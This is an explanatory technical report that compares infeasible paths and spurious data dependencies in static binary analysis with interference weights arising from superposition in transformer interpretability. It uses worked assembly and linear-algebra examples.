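# Infeasible paths in binary analysis and interference weights in neural networks

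## What are infeasible paths and interference weights, and why compare them?

Binary analysis is the study of compiled programs, usually without their source code. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained neural network performs from its parameters. Researchers in both fields draw graphs of influence, which show where one instruction supplies a value to another or one unit of a network excites another. Some of the influences in these graphs play no part in what the program or network actually does. This report calls them *spurious dependencies*. Many of those in programs come from routes through the code that no input can trigger, while those in networks come from connections between units that have to share the same space.

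### Compiled programs and their paths

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a *compiled binary*, a file of machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes. Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *WYSINWYX* that an analysis of the source can miss certain bugs and vulnerabilities because the processor never runs the source. Analysts often don't have the source anyway. A company that wants to vet a device driver for back doors typically has only a *stripped* executable, a binary without the table of names and types that a debugger would use. Reps, Lim and colleagues (2010), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, list many things that such a file lacks, including variables, types and even a reliable distinction between a number and a memory address, since the two look the same at run time. Loading a local variable becomes an instruction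 such as `mov eax,[ebp-12]`, which subtracts 12 from the contents of one register, treats the result as an address, and copies the contents of that address into another register.

An analyzer has to recover some of the program's structure. The *control-flow graph* has a node for each block of instructions and an edge for each possible jump from one block to another. A comparison such as "is this register zero?" usually gives a block two outgoing edges, one for each answer. Two instructions have a *data dependency* when one writes a value to a register or memory and the other may read it. Compiler writers call such a write and read a def-use (definition-use) pair. To find out whether data received over a network can end up in a sensitive memory write, an analyst looks for a chain of data dependencies.

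The control-flow graph contains more routes than the program can take. To follow a route, an input must produce every branch outcome along it, and the conjunction of those outcomes is the *path condition*. An *infeasible path* is a route that no input can make the program follow, because its path condition contradicts itself. *A Survey of Infeasible Path Detection* (Ding, Tan and Liu, 2012) gives a very simple example in which a program tests x ≥ 0 at one branch and x < 0 at a later one, and the graph includes a route on which both tests succeed.

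An impossible path can create a spurious dependency. Pathade and Khedker (2022), in *Computing Maximum Fixed Point Solutions over Feasible Paths in Data Flow Analyses*, give the example of a program that sets a variable a to 0 if an integer z is 0 or less, and otherwise leaves a unchanged. The two paths rejoin, and the program later tests whether a is greater than 5. That test cannot succeed if a has just been set to 0, but the graph still contains an edge from the test to the code that runs when it succeeds. An analysis that only tracks which assignments can reach which reads will therefore list "a becomes 0" as a possible source for any read of a in that code. It will also allow z to have any value there, although z must be at least 1.

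Infeasible paths are common. Pathade and Khedker cite evidence from the Linux kernel that between 9 and 40% of conditional statements lead to at least one infeasible path. In their own benchmark programs, an average of 60% of functions had one (the geometric mean, which a few extreme programs affect less, was 29%). When they blocked the information that travels along the infeasible paths they could detect, the number of def-use pairs fell by 2.87% on average and by 13.6% at most. Warnings about possibly uninitialised variables fell by 18.5% on average, but the geometric mean was only 3%, so a few programs account for most of that reduction. These reductions are lower bounds on the spurious share, because undetected infeasible paths remain. They were also measured on source code, and the spurious share would probably be larger in a stripped binary, where the analyzer also has to guess at the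 variables.

### What static and dynamic analysis each see

*Static analysis* draws conclusions from code without running it, while *dynamic analysis* draws them from what happens when the code runs on particular inputs. As Ernst (2003) explains in *Static and dynamic analysis*, a static analyzer has to account for every possible execution, usually infinitely many, so it works with a simplified model of the program's state. Its reports must hold whatever the omitted details are, so they are often weaker than the truth. In Ernst's example, a function returns the absolute value of its argument, and a static analyzer might report that the result is non-negative, or only that it is a number. Both reports are correct, but the second is nearly useless.

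An analysis is *sound* if its results hold for every input and in every environment. Static analyzers achieve soundness through *over-approximation*, which means they describe a set of behaviours that includes every real one and possibly some impossible ones. A *false positive* is a reported item, such as a dependency or a warning, that doesn't correspond to anything that can happen. Infeasible paths remain in the analysis because no algorithm can decide feasibility for every path of every program, and because practical analyzers save computation by merging information from different paths where they meet.

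Soundness always depends on assumptions, and in machine code those assumptions can fail. Reps and colleagues describe a small program in which a loop sometimes writes past the end of a two-element array and overwrites the current function's return address. On those runs, the function "returns" to the start of a different function. A typical source-code analyzer assumes that return addresses stay intact, so it never examines that path. Its graph is missing an edge, which is a *false negative*, and for someone looking for security holes this may be a much worse error than a false positive.

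Dynamic analysis does not need to approximate. On many programs, static analyzers cannot determine whether two pointers refer to the same address, but Ernst notes that at run time this takes a single comparison. The weakness of dynamic analysis is that the tested inputs may not resemble future ones. If a dependency never appears in testing, the results alone are not enough to tell whether it is impossible or the tests were poor.

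### Networks and their weights

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between. Its coefficients, called *weights* or parameters, are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a series of *tokens* (words or fragments of words), gives every possible next token a score, or *logit*, and computes probabilities from these scores. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately.

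Static analysis of a network means drawing conclusions from these weights. Dynamic analysis means running the network on particular texts and recording its *activations*, the values its units take on those texts.

All the layers of a transformer pass information through the *residual stream*, a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the stream is just a running sum and does no processing of its own. The direct connection between two layers can therefore be described by multiplying the matrix with which the earlier layer writes to the stream by the matrix with which the later layer reads from it, however many other layers lie in between. The paper named the entries of such products *virtual weights*.

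A virtual weight is only useful to read if we know what it connects. Single neurons are poor units for this because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers look instead for *features*, a term that Olah (2022) acknowledges is hard to define in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. His simple definition is a meaningful property of the input that the network encodes as a direction in the space of activations. He prefers a vaguer definition, the independent units into which a representation can be broken down, because the simple one excludes features that no human would understand. The simple definition is enough for reading a graph, so here a feature means a direction, or a learned unit, that responds to one recognisable property of the input.

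Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. The usual picture comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which trained very small networks to represent five features in a flat plane. Each feature is an arrow from the centre, and a plane has room for only two arrows at right angles. When the features are active most of the time, the network keeps the two most important and drops the other three. When each feature is active only rarely, the network represents more of them, even though their arrows are no longer all at right angles. If all five are spaced evenly, like the corners of a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, each of its neighbours then registers cos 72°, about 0.31, without being active, and this is called *interference*. The network can tolerate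 it because rare features seldom occur together and a later nonlinear step can cut small values to zero.

To get features out of an MLP layer, researchers train a *transcoder*, a much wider substitute that learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input while most of its units stay at zero. Those units serve as the features. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) can also write to several later layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs with up to 30 million features on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and with up to 10 million on a small 18-layer model. Even the largest CLT for the small model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy cases. The connections between such features therefore describe the substitute, and they describe the original network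 only as far as the two agree.

A virtual weight between two features is the product of what one writes and what the other reads. This number is the same for every text. An *interference weight* is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Interference weights exist because features share dimensions, so one feature's output overlaps with the direction another feature reads even where the connection doesn't help the model.

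*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) adopts this definition. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) also considers a different definition, which treats interference as the gap between the observed weights and the ideal weights that the features would have had without superposition. An advantage of the behavioural definition is that one can apply it to a single weight at a time.

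Turner and colleagues give an example from a transformer with one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the logits favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Other paths outweigh this one and the model gets the word right, but someone who looked only at the largest weights would get the wrong idea of what the model predicts after "IN". Both ends of the connection are tokens, so this case doesn't involve a transcoder either, and badly chosen features can't be the cause.

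Two measures distinguish such weights from useful ones. *Effectiveness* is the estimated size of a weight's effect on the model's output distribution. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. Loss is a penalty for poor predictions, and training tries to minimise it. A harmful weight, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", has negative helpfulness because the model predicts better without it.

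Olah and colleagues call interference weights "real" insofar as they describe connections the model has. The connection from "IN" to "utions" adds to the sum whenever "IN" appears in a text, whereas no run of a program ever follows an infeasible path. The definition of an interference weight also depends on the text used to measure it, because a weight is "irrelevant or harmful" only with respect to that text, while infeasibility is a claim about every possible input.

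### Why put the two side by side

The number of possible inputs to a neural network grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody is going to understand a large network by going through its inputs. Olah points out that the same is true of an operating system, yet people can reverse engineer compiled software because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, so networks could be studied in the same way if anyone can learn to read the parameters. Olah says he was once invested in considering only realistic inputs, but he argues that these still vary in far too many ways. In almost any photograph, for example, some arbitrary object could enter from any side.

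He compares a network's parameters to a program's binary, and its architecture to the processor or virtual machine that runs it. Activations correspond to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a single variable. A line of code like y = x + 5 means little until one knows what x and y stand for, and a weight likewise means little until one knows the features it connects. He therefore regards finding interpretable features as arguably the central task. He credits Voss and colleagues with comparing parameters to instructions and activations to variables. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had also described their aim in 2021 as something like turning complicated binaries back into readable source code.

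In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out a gap in the analogy. A binary began as source code that somebody wrote, whereas training goes directly from an objective to parameters, with nothing like source code in between. Someone reverse engineering a binary is therefore trying to recover something that once existed, but for a network it is less clear what the right answer would look like.

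Turner and colleagues have the same ambition, to "read a neural network the way we read a computer program". They want a *global* description, one that holds in every context, and the weights are the natural place to look for it because they stay the same whatever the input. The result is a very large graph. Written out as virtual weights, their tiny model grows from 2.9 million parameters to roughly 331 million, and a large virtual weight can connect two components that never interact on real text. Olah, Turner and Conerly think interference weights may be the fundamental bottleneck for such global analysis.

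Interpretability researchers have so far mostly worked around the problem with *attribution graphs*, which show the influences between active features on a single prompt. The strength of each edge is the virtual weight times the activation of the source feature, so a feature that is inactive on that prompt contributes nothing, however large its weights. If two features never show *coactivation*, meaning that they are never active on the same token, an interference weight between them cannot clutter a graph of what happens at that token. This is a dynamic analysis, with the usual limitation that each graph describes only one prompt.

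Researchers in both fields want a description that holds for all inputs, and when they derive one from the code or the weights alone, they get a graph with too many edges. Olah and the other interpretability researchers named above make the general comparison between a network's parameters and a compiled binary. This report adds a narrower parallel between infeasible paths and interference weights, and between the ways of filtering out each, which appears in none of these works.

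## Why do binary analyzers report dependencies that no execution produces?

The program below is in x86 assembly language, the readable form of machine code. The registers eax and ebx are storage slots inside the processor.

```
1        mov   ebx, 0          ; ebx becomes 0
2        test  eax, eax        ; is eax zero?
3        jz    join            ; if it is, jump past the load
4        mov   ebx, [secret]   ; ebx becomes the secret
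5  join: test  eax, eax        ; is eax zero?
6        jnz   done            ; if it isn't, jump past the send
7        push  ebx             ; hand ebx to the send routine
8        call  send
9  done: ...
```

The value of eax comes from outside. Other instructions may stand between lines 4 and 5, as long as none of them changes eax. The code never sends the secret, because it loads the secret only if eax is nonzero and sends ebx only if eax is zero. But there are two branches with two outcomes each, so the control-flow graph has four paths:

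| Path | Loads the secret? | Sends ebx? | Path condition | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | eax ≠ 0 and eax = 0 | no |
| B | yes | no | eax ≠ 0 and eax ≠ 0 | yes |
| C | no | yes | eax = 0 and eax = 0 | yes (it sends 0) |
| D | no | no | eax = 0 and eax ≠ 0 | no |

Path A is the only one that would leak the secret, and no input can make the program follow it.

A standard analysis called *reaching definitions* nevertheless reports the leak. It computes which assignments could have supplied each register's value at each point in the program. After line 1, the only candidate for ebx is line 1, and after line 4, the only candidate is line 4. Two edges lead into line 5, one from the jump in line 3 and one from line 4, so the analyzer stores the union {1, 4} there. Lines 5 and 6 don't assign to ebx, so the set reaches line 7 unchanged. Line 7 reads ebx, so the analyzer lists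 line 4 as a possible source, in effect joining the first half of path B to the second half of path C.

Tracking eax as well doesn't help if the analyzer tracks each register separately. Along the edge from line 3, eax is zero, and along the edge from line 4 it is nonzero, so after the merge it could be anything. Line 6 then continues to line 7 only if eax is 0. At line 7, the analyzer has recorded that eax is 0 and that ebx is either 0 or the secret, but it has lost the fact that ebx holds the secret only when eax is nonzero.

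Real programs have the same pattern. *Using Targeted Symbolic Execution for Reducing False-Positives in Dataflow Analysis* (Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a false alarm from FlowDroid, a tool that tracks where private data can go, in an Android app called Love calculator. The app's code fetches a secret and leaks it if a certain flag is true. The flag can be true only if a method has received a callback object, and in the paper's slightly simplified version of the code, that method's only caller doesn't pass one. FlowDroid still reports the leak because it ignores conditions by design, as is common in tools of this kind.

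### Merging facts where paths join

The textbook definitions make it clear where the false leak comes in. Each step of a program has a *transfer function*, which turns the facts that hold before the step into the facts that hold after it. Chaining these functions along a path p gives a function f_p for the whole path. A *meet* operation, written ⊓, combines facts from different paths. For reaching definitions, the meet is the union of sets. There are then three possible answers to the question of what holds at a point n:

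- Meet over feasible paths: the meet of f_p(start) over every path p to n that some input can follow.
- Meet over all paths: the meet of f_p(start) over every path p to n in the graph.
- Maximum fixed point: the most precise solution of the equations In(n) = ⊓ f_m(In(m)), where m ranges over the immediate predecessors of n and In(n) is the fact stored at n.

Only the first definition mentions feasibility. At line 7 of the example, it correctly gives {1} as the source of ebx, while the other two give {1, 4}. The meet over all paths includes path A because A is in the graph. To compute the maximum fixed point, the analyzer stores one fact at each point rather than tracking paths separately. It recomputes each fact from those at the neighbouring points and repeats this until nothing changes. Pathade and Khedker explain that this solution is computable because it keeps a single fact per point,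 whereas no algorithm can compute either of the other two for every program.

Merging early or late gives the same result for reaching definitions, because each step treats every assignment independently. With numbers, early merging can lose more information. Suppose one branch sets x = 1 and y = 2, the other sets x = 2 and y = 1, and the program then computes z = x + y. Each path gives z = 3. An analyzer that merges first and stores ranges finds that x and y each lie between 1 and 2, so z lies between 2 and 4. Both paths are feasible, so infeasible paths do not cause this error.

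*Flow-insensitive* analysis is even coarser because it ignores the order of instructions and merges facts from the whole program. In the example, it would report that ebx may hold the secret at line 2, before the load.

An analyzer could instead follow each path separately. If it tracked eax along path A, it would reach line 7 with no possible value left for eax and could discard the path. Pathade and Khedker acknowledge this advantage but point out that path-by-path analysis doesn't scale.

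### Why an analyzer can't discard every infeasible path

Each two-way branch doubles the number of paths if the program reaches it regardless of which way the earlier branches went. The example has two such branches and therefore four paths, and 30 in a row would give more than a billion. A loop adds a path for every possible number of repetitions, which is why Ding and colleagues say that a program usually has infinitely many paths.

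*BDA* (Zhang, You et al., 2019) picks paths through real binaries at random, and it has to count them to give each an equal chance. It allows 600,000 bits for each count, enough for a number with about 180,000 decimal digits, even after limiting how often most loops can repeat. By comparison, a program with n instructions has at most n² pairs of instructions that could depend on each other. Storing one merged fact per program point keeps the scale of the analysis closer to the size of the program than to the number of its paths.

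No analyzer could settle every case, even with unlimited computing time. Suppose the example ran an arbitrary program P, then loaded the secret and sent it. The send would depend on the load in a real execution only if P eventually finished, so an analyzer that was always right about dependencies could decide whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Bodík, Gupta and Soffa (1997), in *Refining Data Flow Information Using Infeasible Paths*, therefore say it is impossible to identify all infeasible paths, and aim to find some of them.

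Strictly speaking, this result applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so an analyzer could in principle check them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical. A constraint solver can often determine whether a single path is possible, because the path condition is finite and involves registers of fixed size. Showing that *every* path from a write to a read is impossible is much harder.

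### What is missing from a binary

A source code analyzer merges facts in the same way and would report the same false leak. Stripped binaries add further sources of error because they no longer contain the program's variables.

Dependencies through registers are easy to find because every instruction names the registers it uses, but dependencies through memory are harder. Zhang and colleagues compare the source lines `a = 0` and `b = a` with their compiled forms, `mov [rax], 0` and `mov rbx, [rcx]`. In the source, the second line clearly reads what the first one wrote. In the binary, this is true only if rcx holds the same address during the read as rax did during the write, which depends on everything the program did to those registers before. Two expressions that refer to the same location are *aliases*. An analyzer that must not miss any dependency has to report one whenever it can't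 rule out an alias.

*Value-set analysis* (VSA) is the standard attempt to narrow these possibilities. It computes, for every point in the program, an over-approximation of the numbers and addresses that each register and memory location could hold (Balakrishnan and Reps, 2004, *Analyzing Memory Accesses in x86 Executables*).

The analyzer first needs a substitute for variables. Addresses of global variables and stack positions of local variables often appear as constants in the machine code, and the analyzer treats the memory between one such constant and the next as a unit, called an *a-loc* (abstract location). These units don't always match the programmer's variables. In one of Balakrishnan and Reps's examples, the code fills the first half of a ten-element array with one value and the second half with another. The machine code contains the addresses of the first and sixth elements, so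 the array becomes two a-locs. The split helps here, because the analyzer can determine that a read of the first element doesn't depend on the writes to the second half. A source-code tool from the same family treats the array as a single object and includes those writes as dependencies. But one a-loc can also cover several variables, and then the analyzer treats a write to one of them as a possible source for a read of another.

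The analyzer also divides memory into regions, one for global data, one for each procedure and one for each instruction that requests memory while the program runs. If such an instruction runs a thousand times, the thousand blocks share one region. When the program writes to one block, the analyzer adds the new value to those recorded for the region but keeps the old ones, because the other blocks may still hold them. Suppose our program kept the secret in such a block and overwrote it with 0 before sending the block's contents. The analyzer would still include the secret among the possible values.

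### Address sets as strided intervals

A set of possible addresses can be very large, so VSA stores each set as a *strided interval*. Zhang and colleagues write this as s[l, u], where s is the stride, meaning the numbers l, l + s, l + 2s and so on up to u. For example, 2[0, 8] is {0, 2, 4, 6, 8}.

The stride keeps the analyzer from considering misaligned reads that the program never makes. Suppose a pointer holds either 1000 or 1004, the addresses of two neighbouring four-byte variables. A plain range from 1000 to 1004 would also contain 1001, and a four-byte read at 1001 would return three bytes of one variable and one byte of the other. If the program uses the value it reads as an address, the analyzer would then have to allow for an address that never occurs in any execution. The strided interval 4[1000, 1004] contains only 1000 and 1004.

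Many sets can't be represented exactly as a strided interval. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a pointer's possible offsets are {0, 2} on one branch and {0, 100} on the other. After the branches join, the smallest strided interval that contains all three offsets is 2[0, 100], which has 51 members. Suppose the program writes one byte through this pointer and later reads one byte at offset 50 or 60. The interval for the read, 10[50, 60], is exact, but the interval for the write also contains 50 and 60, so the analyzer reports that the read may depend on the write. No execution produces this dependency, because the program only ever writes at offset 0, 2 or 100.

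Arithmetic introduces more spurious values. To add two strided intervals, VSA adds their lower bounds and their upper bounds, and takes the greatest common divisor of their strides as the new stride. Adding 4[0, 8] to 6[0, 6] gives 2[0, 14], which has eight members. The real sums are 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 14, so 2 and 12 are spurious. Zhang and colleagues point out that such errors accumulate over a whole-program analysis until many instructions appear able to access any address in memory. In a word-processing program from the SPEC 2000 benchmark set, VSA reports a false dependency between one write and every memory read that follows it.

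Loops also inflate these sets. In the array example above, the register eax points to the element that the program is about to fill, and each repetition of the loop adds 4 to it. The set of possible addresses keeps growing as the analyzer goes round the loop, so the analyzer *widens* the set, replacing the growing upper bound with infinity, to make sure that the analysis stops. The loop ends when a counter in a different register, ecx, reaches 5, and no instruction tests eax itself. Without further information, the write therefore appears able to reach any address above the start of the array in steps of four, including the procedure's return address, which makes an ordinary loop look like an attack that hijacks the program. Balakrishnan and Reps fixed this with a second analysis that finds linear relations between registers. Here it finds that eax equals the stack pointer plus 4 × ecx plus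 4. Since ecx runs from 0 to 4, the analyzer can correctly limit the write to the first five elements.

Their measurements suggest that such precision was hard to achieve overall. They compared VSA with a crude version that treats any value read from memory as completely unknown. On six programs, VSA reported between 0.8% and 7.1% fewer dependencies than the crude version. For gcc, the count fell from 5.97 million to 5.92 million. The VSA implementation was an early prototype that assumed library calls have no effect, and the counts don't show how many of the remaining dependencies are spurious. Zhang and colleagues later found that, on the programs VSA could process, it reported about six times as many dependencies as their own sampling method.

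### Unresolved jumps and mismatched returns

Value sets also affect the control-flow graph. An *indirect jump* goes to an address that the program computes while it runs. Compilers often use one to choose among many cases, with a table of destinations. Balakrishnan and Reps give the example of `jmp 1000[eax*4]`, which looks up its destination in a table that starts at address 1000. If the analyzer computes that eax lies between 0 and 9, it adds an edge for each of the ten table entries, at 1000, 1004 and so on up to 1036. If only three of those values ever occur, seven of the edges may be spurious, and so may every dependency along them.

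Too much imprecision in the values can also cause missing dependencies. If the analyzer concludes that the table entries could hold any address, adding every possible edge would make the graph useless, so the implementation by Balakrishnan and Reps adds none and warns the user that the results may be incomplete. Calls through function pointers raise the same problem.

Ordinary calls create impossible paths of a different kind. Suppose a program twice calls a procedure that only returns its argument. The first call passes the secret, and the program never outputs the result. The second call passes 0, and the program outputs the result. The graph has an edge from each call to the start of the procedure, and an edge from the end of the procedure to the point after each call. It therefore contains a path that enters from the first call and returns to the point after the second, and along this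 path the secret reaches the output. No normal execution follows this path, because the processor returns to the address that the call stored on the stack.

A *context-insensitive* analyzer, which doesn't distinguish between callers, will report this leak. The 2004 version of VSA was context-insensitive and merged the arguments from all callers at the start of each procedure. Source analyzers can make the same mistake, but a binary analyzer also has to work out where procedures begin and end and which stack values are arguments, because an x86 executable doesn't record either.

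### Infeasible paths and imprecise values are different causes

A dependency through memory or a register is real if some execution performs the write and then the read on the same location, with nothing overwriting it in between. A reported dependency can be false because no execution gets from the write to the read without overwriting the written value. It can also be false because, in every execution that does, the write and the read use different locations.

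The false leak in the eax/ebx program is due to an infeasible path. The location is a register, which has no address to estimate, so better address sets would not remove the leak from the report. The false dependency between offsets {0, 2, 100} and {50, 60} is due to imprecise values. Every path in that example may be feasible, and removing all infeasible paths from the graph would not remove the dependency. The two causes are easy to confuse because both often arise where paths join. Ding and colleagues list them as separate reasons why data-flow analysis loses precision: it carries facts along impossible combinations of branches, and it joins facts from different paths into one approximation.

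The two causes can reinforce each other. Compilers that run out of registers store values on the stack and load them back later. Suppose the program does this with eax between lines 4 and 5, and an instruction between the store and the load writes to an address that the analyzer can't determine. The analyzer then has to assume that this write may have changed the stored value. It can no longer establish that the two tests contradict each other, so imprecise address information makes an infeasible path look feasible. Spurious edges from an indirect jump also combine the two causes. A path that uses such an edge is infeasible because no input can follow it, but the edge is in the graph only because of an imprecise value set.

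### How common infeasible paths are

Bodík and colleagues trace many infeasible paths to *branch correlation*, where something earlier on a path determines the outcome of a later branch. In the eax/ebx program, it is an earlier branch. It can also be the assignment of a constant or a memory access. For example, if a program has already used a pointer successfully, a later test for whether that pointer is null must fail.

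Pathade and Khedker cite a 1997 paper by Bodík and colleagues for the range of 9 to 40% of conditional statements, but that paper mentions only large programs, not the Linux kernel. In their own experiments on the integer programs of the SPEC95 benchmark set, Bodík and colleagues eliminated an average of 2.2% of the definition-use pairs as infeasible. Their implementation could only handle comparisons between a variable and a constant, about 45% of the branches, so the true share may well be higher. Pathade and Khedker found a similar average of 2.87% on 30 other programs in 2022, but they used the detection method of Bodík and colleagues, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

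Counts of paths give much higher figures. Ding and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Vergilio and others in which a few simple rules correctly identified nearly half of 880 sample paths as infeasible. They also cite 1990 work by Malevris and others, which found that the probability that a path is feasible falls roughly exponentially with the number of conditions on it. In *Pruning Infeasible Paths via Graph Transformations and Symbolic Execution* (2016), Aissat, Gaudel and colleagues say that infeasible paths can greatly outnumber feasible ones. Their example is a short program that merges two sorted arrays. Its first loop runs until one array is used up, and two later loops, one for each array, copy whatever remains. Any path that enters both later loops is infeasible, because at least one array has nothing left.

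According to *Improving Data-flow Analysis with Path Profiles*, programs execute only a small fraction of their potential paths. An unexecuted path may still be feasible, so this fraction doesn't show how many paths are infeasible.

The evidence on false positives is less exact. Arzt and colleagues examined reports from data-flow tools on large Android apps and found that most of the false positives lay on paths that can't run, though they give no percentage. Some of these paths required the operating system's version number to be above 5 and below 3 at the same time. None of these figures comes from stripped native binaries.

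A program can have mostly infeasible paths and still have few spurious dependencies because many paths usually connect the same write and read. Zhang and colleagues give a small program with four paths, three of which produce the same dependency. If two of those three were infeasible, the dependency would still be real. A dependency is spurious only if every path that could carry the value is infeasible. This happens in the eax/ebx program because path A, the only route from the load to the send, is infeasible.

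## Why do virtual weights connect features that are never active together?

The false leak in the eax/ebx program appears because the analyzer loses precision when it merges facts from different paths. Virtual weights, by contrast, are exact products of known parameters, so a better algorithm would return the same numbers. But a virtual weight measures only how strongly two features are connected, not whether they are ever active on the same token.

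### Computing a virtual weight

Every feature of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has an *encoder*, the vector it uses to read from the residual stream at its own layer. It also has a separate *decoder*, the vector it writes, for its own layer and for each later layer. The feature's input is the inner product of its encoder with the stream, which is the sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products. The feature's activation equals this input if the input is above a threshold, and is zero otherwise.

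Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight from a source feature s to a target feature t in a later layer as

V(s, t) = (sum of the decoders of s for layers ℓ_s to ℓ_t − 1) · (encoder of t),

where ℓ_s and ℓ_t are the layers at which s and t read. If s reads at layer 3 and t at layer 6, the sum covers the decoders for layers 3, 4 and 5. The decoder for layer 6 doesn't count, because t reads the stream before layer 6 writes to it. If the weight is 0.6 and s is active at strength 2, s adds 1.2 to the input of t.

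A virtual weight measures only the direct route from a source feature to a target feature, through the residual stream at a single token. The source can also influence the target through attention heads, which carry its output to other tokens, or through features in between. Unlike the virtual weight, these indirect routes depend on the text.

In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

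### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and the source s writes (1, 0). Three targets read from the stream:

| Target | Reads | Virtual weight from s | Ever active on the same token as s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | yes |
| t2 | (0.9, −0.44) | 0.9 | never |
| t3 | (0.2, 0.98) | 0.2 | yes |

The weight to t2, for example, is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × (−0.44) = 0.9. Anyone who ranked the targets by weight would conclude that s mainly drives t2, although the two are never active together.

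t2 can stay inactive despite the strong input from s because other features also write to the stream. Suppose another feature, u, writes (0, 1) and is active whenever s is, both at strength 1. The stream then contains (1, 1), which gives t1 an input of 1.4, t3 an input of 1.18 and t2 an input of 0.46. If the threshold is 0.5, t1 and t3 become active but t2 does not, because u cancels about half of the input from s and the remainder is below the threshold. On other texts, some feature might write (0.5, −1) instead, which would give t2 an input of 0.89 and make it active without s.

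The network could have avoided the misleading weight by having t2 read in a different direction, but this would have moved the interference to a different pair. Only targets that read along (0, 1) or (0, −1) have a weight of zero from s. If t2 read along (0, 1), another source that writes in the direction t3 reads would add 0.98 to t2's input, instead of the −0.25 it adds in the original arrangement.

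### How much interference is unavoidable

Features that outnumber the dimensions have to overlap, like the five arrows of the pentagon described earlier. A little linear algebra gives the minimum amount of overlap. Suppose each of n sources has one target of its own, connected to it with a weight of 1, and is unrelated to the other n − 1 targets. Ideally, the n × n matrix of virtual weights would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. But this matrix is the product of an n × d matrix of write vectors and a d × n matrix of read vectors, where d is the number of dimensions, so its rank is at most d. If a matrix has rank d or less and its diagonal entries add up to n, the squares of all its entries add up to at least n²/d. The diagonal supplies n of this total. The mean square of the other weights is therefore at least

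(n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

For five features in two dimensions this is 0.375, and its square root gives a typical unwanted weight a size of about 0.61. The pentagon achieves this minimum, with weights of 0.31 from each feature to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the two features farther away. For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the typical size is at least 0.06, which is small, but every source has 4,095 such weights. The formula assumes that each source has exactly one target, and other patterns of connections could need fewer dimensions.

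In the one-layer model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the direct path from input tokens to logits has 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million, virtual weights, but they all come from two matrices with about a million entries each. The virtual weights can't each be set separately during training, because changing one requires changing a vector that thousands of others share.

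### How one connection leaks into another

Networks have weight matrices between layers as well as direct connections through the residual stream, and both layers may hold features in superposition. Olah calls the consequence *weight superposition* in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. He imagines "ideal weights", the connections that the features would have if each had its own dimension. The network has to fit all of these into one smaller matrix.

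In the simplest version of this picture, the smaller matrix is a sum with one term for each ideal weight. Write x_i for the direction of source i, y_j for the direction of target j, and W*(i, j) for the ideal weight between them. If all the directions have length 1, the observed weight between source k and target l is

W(k, l) = sum over all i and j of W*(i, j) × (x_i · x_k) × (y_j · y_l).

The term with i = k and j = l is the ideal weight, and every other term is leakage. Suppose source i should excite target j with a weight of 1, while k and l are unrelated. If the two sources overlap by 0.5 and the two targets by 0.4, then a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 also appears between k and l. Nothing leaks if either overlap is zero. In a large network, a single observed weight may contain thousands of these terms.

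However, a sum may be the wrong model of how ideal weights combine. In an appendix to their 2025 note, Olah and colleagues consider two features that share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. The network has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this, but the formula above would add the two contributions and give 4. Olah and colleagues suspect that in some cases the ideal weights combine more like a maximum than a sum. In those cases, the ideal weights could not be recovered with compressed sensing, a set of mathematical methods for recovering many sparse quantities from fewer measurements, because it works only if the map from ideal to observed weights is linear.

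### Why training leaves these weights in place

Training puts pressure on an interference weight only if the weight affects the loss. The toy network from *Toy Models of Superposition* shows when it does. This network compresses its input features into fewer dimensions, reads them back along the same directions, adds a constant called a bias to each, and sets negative results to zero. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the input.

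Suppose two features, i and j, have directions with an inner product of −0.3, and the bias is zero for now. If only i is active, at strength 1, the network computes −0.3 for j and sets it to zero, which is the correct output, so the overlap causes no error. If both are active at strength 1, the output for each is 0.7 instead of 1, and the squared errors add up to 0.18. The average squared error from the overlap is therefore 0.18 times the probability that both are active, which is zero for a pair that is never active together.

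With an overlap of +0.3, the network outputs 0.3 for j instead of zero when only i is active. A bias of −0.3 would remove this error but would also lower the output for j when j is active. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks use slightly negative biases and compensate with longer feature vectors. Positive interference therefore also causes no error if the features are never active together and the bias is negative enough to remove it.

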